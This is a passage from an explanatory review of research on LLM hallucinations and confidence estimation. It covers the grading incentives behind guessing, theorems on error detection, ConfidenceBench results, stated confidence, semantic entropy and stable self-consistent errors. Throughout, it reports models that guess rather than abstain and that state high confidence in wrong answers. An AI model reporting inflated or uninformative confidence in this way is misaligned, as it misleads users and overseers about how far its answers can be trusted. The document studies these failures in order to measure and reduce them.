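err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only a million examples it falls to about 0.08, so "at least 20%" is shorthand for the result with a great deal of data.

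Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, by describing a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about sr. That algorithm remembers every date it has seen, including those it saw only once. So a model needn't get the one-off facts wrong, and the bound uses them only to estimate how much is missing from the training data.

The singleton rate is only a minimum for the error rate, which can be far higher. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear many times in training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Counting letters is another example. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly found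 two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because the model reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

A boiler manual contains both kinds of material. Thousands of documents describe the general way to refill a heating system, so a model can learn it as it learns grammar. But which valve to open on a rare make of boiler may be as arbitrary as a birthday. The model can therefore write a procedure that follows the usual pattern at every step but names the wrong valve.

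### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best strategy.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 given to a fair answer with factual errors.

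Such grading can rank two models in the opposite order from the one a cautious user would choose. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
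| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering with probability p of being right earns, on average,

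p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the best expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) If the chatbot is 60% confident that 1.5 bar is the right pressure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would have an expected score of 0.6. Moon's experiments used the same rule on a different scale, with t points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

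Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers, but telling the model the penalty in mainstream benchmarks is new. When the penalty is stated, one model can adapt to it and score best at every penalty, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model scores best at some penalties and a bold one at others.

Kalai and colleagues illustrated this with four leading models from late 2025 and a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

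This is good evidence that the usual tests favour guessing. It is weaker evidence of how much of the guessing in today's chatbots they caused, because the study did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results. The rule also assumes p is known, but the experiments in the previous section showed that a model can be given the threshold and still lack a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Developers can also build such payoffs into training, as discussed in "Training a model to state honest probabilities".

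### Learning from true statements alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked when a separate program could, in principle, learn to catch the errors. They adapted a model of learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967.

In this model, a "language" is a set of statements, and the target language K is the set of all true statements. The detector isn't given K, but it has a list of candidate languages, each a possible set of all true statements. It receives the members of K one at a time, in any order, and every member eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to a candidate language or to G, the set of everything the chatbot would output. After each example, it guesses whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some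 point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a collection of languages if and only if some algorithm can identify the language itself, meaning that it eventually settles on K. One direction is simple, because once an algorithm has found K, the detector can search all possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. For the converse, they run the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a chatbot's output. Candidates that lack some true statement are eliminated when that statement appears, and the detector rejects those that contain statements outside K, which eventually leaves K as the first remaining candidate on the list.

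Identification is often impossible. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it requires every language in the collection to have a finite "tell-tale" set of members that no smaller language in the collection fully contains.

A collection of boilers can fail this condition. Suppose there are infinitely many makes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the standard filling procedure works either on all of them or on all except one. The chatbot says the procedure works on every make. The detector receives only true reports, such as that the procedure works on makes 5, 2 and 9. If no report has covered make 731, that make may be the exception, or its report may not have arrived yet.

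Someone who controls the order of the reports can exploit this. They hold back make 731 and report the others until the detector flags an error, which it must eventually do because 731 might really be the exception. Then they report that the procedure works on make 731, hold back a different make, and repeat. Every make eventually appears, so the chatbot was right, but the detector keeps raising false alarms forever.

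Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a different collection of languages, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples equals the right number once that number has appeared, which makes the collection identifiable. The theorem doesn't depend on this illustration.

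Detection becomes possible when the examples also include false statements labeled as false. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement in some order, each marked true or false. It can start with the verdict that the chatbot makes no errors, then check whether the chatbot would produce each statement marked false. If the chatbot would wrongly say that the procedure works on make 731, the detector catches the error when that statement arrives marked false. This strategy works for every countable collection of languages, and the detector changes its verdict at most once.

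The impossibility result assumes that the examples omit falsehoods and never identify them as false, but real text sometimes points out that a claim is false. If K had to contain either "the procedure works on make 731" or "the procedure does not work on make 731", no candidate language could be a strict subset of another. Angluin's condition would then hold, and true statements alone would be enough to learn K in the limit. Likewise, one true birthday rules out 364 others for a reader who knows that people have only one. But few manuals list all the procedures that would fail, so the assumption is nearly true for much practical advice.

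### What "in the limit" leaves out

A detector that succeeds in the limit makes only finitely many mistakes, but it may make a million or more, and it gets no signal when it has made its last one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs, how much computing it requires and what happens when some labels are wrong.

The detector also judges the chatbot as a whole, without prompts, and its verdict is "hallucinates" if even one statement in the output is false. The user with the dead gauge needs to know whether one particular answer is correct, which that verdict doesn't show.

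The positive theorem is thus easy to overrate, because its detector relies on somebody labelling the errors that the chatbot would make and doesn't learn what errors look like. To judge an unlabelled answer, a detector needs some regularity that links that answer to labelled ones, and for arbitrary facts there may be none. For example, learning that Kalai's birthday is not 3 July rules out only that date and leaves 364 others.

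Karbasi and colleagues think the theorem supports training on human feedback, including RLHF. It does so only to the extent that the people giving feedback know which statements are false. A rater who doesn't know the boiler and prefers the clearer of two repair procedures has recorded a preference, not an outcome label.

### Is checking really harder than refusing?

The two theorems help explain why checking is often harder than refusing, though neither covers refusal, so neither proves it. A developer can label requests for a refusal policy without knowing any of the answers, and the labels stay valid when a new model replaces the old one. To label an answer about the filling loop, somebody has to know the boiler or try the procedure. Without such labels, the developer has mostly true statements to work with, and under the detection theorem those may not be enough.

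Checking an answer is harder than deciding whether to refuse when correctness depends on facts outside the conversation, as it does for most repair advice, but it is not always harder. Refusal can be difficult because the same question about a gas valve may come from a heating engineer or an untrained tenant, and the text may not show which. Reasonable people also disagree about where a policy should draw the line. Some answers are very easy to check. A calculator can mark millions of sums right or wrong, and tests or proof checkers can do the same for some code and mathematics.

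Abstention arguably belongs with checking, because a model can't sensibly say "I don't know" without knowing what it knows. On this view, only refusal would be easy. Like checking, abstention requires outcome labels. A developer needs them to find out when a model should abstain, and has to collect them again when the model changes. A model can follow the t/(1 − t) rule only if it has a good estimate of p.

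But at the moment of answering, abstaining requires less information than checking. To abstain, DeepSeek-V3 needed only some sign that it hadn't learnt Kalai's birthday, not the date. A model can also estimate its chances well without verifying its answer. If it is 60% confident, it may be right to abstain at t = 0.75 even though its answer would have been correct.

### When producing is easier than checking

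Under the bound from Kalai and colleagues, producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The bound doesn't compare recognition with refusal, so recognising a valid statement can still be harder than comparing a request with a policy to decide whether to refuse it.

Another theorem creates a sharper conflict. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of languages, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually produce only new, true statements. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this result. Detecting errors from true examples alone is impossible for many of these collections, so generation now looks like the easier task.

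For example, suppose a program names a new make of boiler each time and states that the standard procedure works on it. At most one make is an exception, so the program is wrong at most once. It never determines whether there was an exception or which make it was.

The two results assume different requirements for a generator. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, it may choose its own subject and leave out most of what is true. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, the original algorithm's output could make up a vanishing share of the language. A later algorithm covers at least half, which is the best possible when the examples may use up the other half. In the setting of Kalai and colleagues, the model has to reproduce the whole distribution of its training text, including the birthdays it never saw. A chatbot is closer to this second setting because the user chooses the subject, and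 a true statement about make 732 doesn't help a user who owns make 731.

The bound also gives little reason to trust a model's check of its own answers. Its classifier is tested on errors picked at random, most of which may have a low probability under the model, but a chatbot tends to write errors that its model gives a high probability. If a model gives the wrong date 3 July a probability of 10%, far above the threshold of 1/364, it will often answer "3 July", and the classifier built from the same probabilities will accept it as valid.

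## Asking fifteen models how sure they are

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This takes one extra sentence in the prompt and works in any chat window, even when the developer withholds token probabilities, as developers of commercial models often do.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, came close to this approach. They showed a model its own answer to a question and asked whether the answer was true. They then read off the probability the model gave to the reply "True", which they called P(True), instead of having it write a percentage. In their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. Changing the format of a multiple-choice question by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy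 and calibration worse.

Most of those models had completed only the first stage of training. By 2023 the popular chatbots had also gone through RLHF. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked these chatbots for a guess and the probability that it was correct. For comparison, they also asked each question ten times and measured agreement, the share of replies that gave the most common answer. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 with stated confidence and 0.140 with agreement. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065. Stated confidence was mainly better in calibration; on TriviaQA, the two scores were about equally good at picking out the answers worth keeping.

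Models have since learned to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Tian and colleagues found that prompting for such reasoning didn't improve stated confidence, but in 2025 *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reported better calibration in six models trained to reason than in models without that training.

### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. The test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so they don't end up in training data.

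There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- High-precision mathematics, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

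The prompt calls for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the whole set three times.

The baseline is a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%. A right answer costs this guesser (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 and a wrong one costs 0.25² = 0.0625. A quarter of the answers are right, so the expected Brier score is

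0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than the baseline. The table below includes all five, and its last column gives the Brier score each participant would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy for every answer.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
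|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
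| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The 0.1875 baseline is harder to match for a model that is right two-thirds of the time than for a random guesser, which is wrong three times in four and so has more predictable outcomes. The last column is a fairer comparison, because it shows what each model would have scored by always stating its own overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the baseline but beat this constant, so its confidence scores carried some information. Three of the 15 models did worse than their constants: Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.001, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.007 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.120. The comparison is demanding, since no model knows its overall accuracy in advance.

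ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score alone this is thin, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tie to three decimals and both vary more than that between runs. The last column gives better support. Claude's confidence scores brought its Brier score about 44% below the constant, and Gemini's brought it 28% below. Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213.

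The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, and the low-effort score varied by 0.016 between runs. The smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano both beat GPT-5 at low effort, which counts against the paper's claim that larger models of the same generation are consistently better calibrated.

### How much the ranking can bear

The three runs used the same questions, so they show how much a model's replies vary between runs but not how well it would do on different questions. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a sampling error of about three percentage points, and for a single category of 50 questions the error is twice that. Models ranked next to each other could easily swap places on another set of questions.

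The categories also differ so much that a model can improve its score a lot just by recognising them. The human volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. A forecaster who knew only these percentages and stated the right one for each category would have a Brier score of 0.157. Stating the overall average each time would give 0.224. Difficulty is rarely so easy to recognise in real conversations, where a question about a common boiler looks much like one about a rare make.

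The unknowable questions may be partly guessable. The stronger models stated about 25% confidence on them but, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, were right far more often than one time in four. The answer options probably contain clues, perhaps because some colours are likelier than others for a kiosk. If so, the models were underconfident, though most people would want them to say 25%.

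If a model refuses or gives no usable answer, the benchmark counts this as a random answer at 25% confidence, so that models can't look better by declining hard questions. Most refusals came on word lookups, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text for policy reasons that have little to do with what they know. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%. Each refusal receives an average penalty of 0.1875. That hurts the score of a model that knew the word, but helps one that would have claimed 90% confidence and been right half the time, since its average penalty would have been 0.41.

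The human comparison is based on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's results in the four categories average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The website for an earlier version, *Confidence Bench*, lists results from early 2025 on 100 questions, with a maximum score of 1,000 and heavy penalties for confident errors. A human tester scored 397, Claude 3.5 Sonnet −574 and Gemini 1.5 Pro −3,714. The questions and scoring have changed since then, but the best models were clearly far behind one careful person and are now roughly level.

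### Results on later models

All three developers have since released newer models, and the evidence on those comes from other tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90% or more in almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out. Across the models from six developers in that study, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right far less than 90% of the time.

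Results on trivia are better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same TriviaQA questions and kept 99. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, but these figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors. The researchers also checked every apparent error by hand and found seven right answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong. Readers should be a little wary of calibration results that nobody has checked this way, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

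Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the other extreme, problems that nobody had solved, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351. Giving 61.7% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.357, so varying the estimates barely improved the score. Part of the overconfidence comes from the design, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. This selection effect can't explain a gap of 51 percentage points by itself, and it would also affect a model that chooses its own projects.

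More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration on questions about future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) used 300 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training data ended. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, though their accuracy was comparable.

### A few favourite numbers

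Models use few of the values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three it used most made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. It still tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, possibly because that benchmark's prompt explained what 25 and 50 mean, or because a quarter of its questions invited a guess.

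Changing the scale to 0–20 helped a little. A difficulty-adjusted measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. But when Dai and Wang set the range to 60–100, the models' scores still bunched near the top. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports similar bunching on a scale of 0 to 9, where most scores were 8 or 9. Turning on reasoning didn't remove the bunching.

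Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got high scores too. The tendency persisted after training that rewarded one model, Qwen3-8B, for a good Brier score. After this training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

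### The same answer, measured differently

If stated confidence measures something stable, it shouldn't matter much how a researcher asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a verbal label such as "fairly confident", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The pairwise correlations between the three were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When models could pass, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score only above a confidence of two-thirds. Yet models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. The correlations are low partly because the scores were bunched together, and scores that hardly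 vary can't track anything closely.

Larger models' confidence scores seem to change less when the prompt is reworded, but the wording still matters. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked about it again with equivalent prompts, such as one that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a company had released only answers scored at 80% or more, rewording the prompt would have changed whether 4% to 9% of answers were released.

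The result of comparing stated confidence with token probability also depends on the prompt, although Tian and colleagues seemed to have settled the comparison in 2023. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four datasets, along with each answer's stated confidence and whether it was right. They kept these fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer when they computed its length-adjusted token probability.

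| Score for the same answers | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.702 |

Stated confidence therefore ranks answers better than token probability when the probability is measured after a bare question, but worse when it is measured after the prompt that produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, which score had the higher AUROC changed by more than chance would explain. Most of the shift appeared when the prompt told the model to give only a short guess, without mentioning confidence. Tian and colleagues used repeated sampling rather than this kind of token score, so their result may well stand. But a claim that one kind of score beats the other means little without the full prompt.

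### Is the number just more text?

A sceptic could argue from these findings that a model writes "90%" the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely tokens, and that a high round number is likely after a fluent answer. Nothing in that process requires the model to check its answer. Joshi (2026), in *Asking LLM for confidence*, concludes that there is no good reason to trust the number. Joshi treats confidence as something a forecaster calculates from information, so two forecasters who have the same information and reason correctly must arrive at the same figure. By that standard, a model that changes its figure when the question is reworded isn't calculating properly. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models which seem well calibrated give lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, which is like rating "it will rain on Saturday" as likelier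 than "it will rain this weekend".

Text can carry information however the model produces it. AUROC values in Dai and Wang's tests ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, and a habit of writing round numbers wouldn't achieve that unless the habit varied with correctness. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, so the confidence stated afterward must reflect something about the attempt. Models also don't seem to adjust their stated confidence to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that it didn't change when wrong answers carried a larger penalty, as an honest estimate shouldn't, although the models then failed to use it when deciding whether to answer.

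The reply refutes the claim that the number is empty, but it doesn't show that the number measures whether a particular answer is right. A score can reach a good AUROC just by being higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Kim and Kang tested this by giving models an answer to rate. The models gave an average of only 18% to answers of the wrong type taken from a different question, so they did respond to what they were rating. But a correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two tied in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. Writing a correct answer in its standard form, rather than under another accepted name, raised confidence by 11 points, about twice as much as being right did.

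These were mostly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. It isn't clear that training fixes the problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other questions, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others, whether or not that answer was right. For example, a chatbot that always names the same wrong valve for a rare boiler would score high on that measure.

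## Asking the same question many times

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, and the disagreement alone showed that at least two were wrong. Agreement, the share of replies that give the most common answer, can therefore serve as a confidence score. If seven of ten replies give a boiler's pressure as 1.5 bar, the score is 0.7.

Replies vary because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Repeated sampling estimates how probable an answer is under the model, however it is worded, even when a chatbot shows only text. But the question needs a fresh chat each time it is asked. An engineer who tested four chatbots for *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* at first left their memory feature on, which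 made the replies artificially consistent.

### From ten answers to one number

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes account of how all the answers split, not just the share of the most common one. Its best-known test is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, which favours the most probable tokens, and treated it as the model's real answer when judging correctness.

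Next, they grouped the ten answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other, given the question. "Fill it to 1.5 bar" and "the pressure should be one and a half bar" belong together. "Between 1 and 2 bar" follows from "1.5 bar" but doesn't imply it, so it goes in another group. The language model GPT-3.5 judged whether one answer implied another. The program compared each new answer with one member of every existing group and started a new group if none matched.

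The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If p_c is the probability of group c, then

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A "discrete" version uses each group's share of the answers instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

Suppose that seven replies say 1.5 bar, two say 1 bar and one says 2 bar. The discrete semantic entropy is

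−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when no two agree.

If the program grouped replies by wording instead of meaning, ten differently phrased replies would form ten groups and have an entropy of 2.30, even if they all gave the answer as 1.5 bar. A model that varied only its phrasing would score the same as one that gave ten conflicting answers. Grouping by meaning lowers the first model's entropy to 0.

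A developer would still need outcome labels to turn entropy into a probability of being right. Dividing 0.80 by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.65, but that is not necessarily a 65% chance of being right. Entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer. A user who received the lone "2 bar" reply would see the same entropy as one who was told 1.5 bar, though the two answers have shares of 0.1 and 0.7.

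Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of mostly factual questions with sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) (in which the model judges its own answer), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy needed no outcome labels, whereas the classifier and P(True) used some.

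The grouping sometimes fails. When one model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. People sometimes disagree on such cases too. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites 87% agreement between human raters on whether one answer implies another, and the same figure between raters and GPT-4.

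### Agreement against the cheaper scores

In models that answer without long reasoning, agreement among repeated answers is usually a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about tables, agreement among five answers from Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.52 for stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 for agreement and 0.30 for stated confidence.

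Token probability can separate right answers from wrong ones better than agreement does, and it needs only one run. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared the scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence, 0.79 for agreement and 0.84 for token probability. Adding agreement to token probability brought no gain on that dataset. The comparison is a little uneven, because the scored answers were right about 50% of the time for stated confidence and agreement, and 61% for token probability.

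Reasoning models change the ranking. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks. They measured agreement, stated confidence, and the plain average of the two. The table gives AUROC.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, eight answers | Agreement, eight answers | Both, two answers |
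|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Agreement among eight answers is a better score than a single stated confidence, but the gain is small for eight times the work. Averaging the stated confidence of the answers that match the majority does better still, and combining both scores from two answers beats using either alone with eight. With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most questions tie, and stated confidence helps rank the tied ones. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and reject alternatives within one long reply, so further samples would add less information.

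### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Suppose the chatbot names the same wrong valve in all ten replies. The replies form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten were right. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. Farquhar and colleagues targeted "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and explicitly excluded errors that a model has consistently learned from its training data.

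Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, agreement will settle near 0.9 however many times someone asks. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate which wrong answers a model favoured on each question, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in other runs where the majority was wrong. It explained less of the agreement in GPT-4.1, especially on competition mathematics.

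Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how the number of stable errors changes with model size. They called an error stable if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all matched it in meaning. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew, while other errors fell sharply. Checking whether sampled answers agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

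Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when none of the wrong answers in a test were stable errors, and 0.36 to 0.54 when all of them were. That drop is expected almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The drop in other scores is more worrying. P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, and token probability from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

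A model can give the same wrong answer most of the times it is asked. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran the model got a confidently wrong result, though usually only two or three students had run each question.

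Those figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. GPQA is deliberately hard, some of its answer keys may be wrong, and part of the agreement came from a bias toward certain option letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. However, a small check on newer models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%.

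Step-by-step reasoning reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In each mode, the models answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

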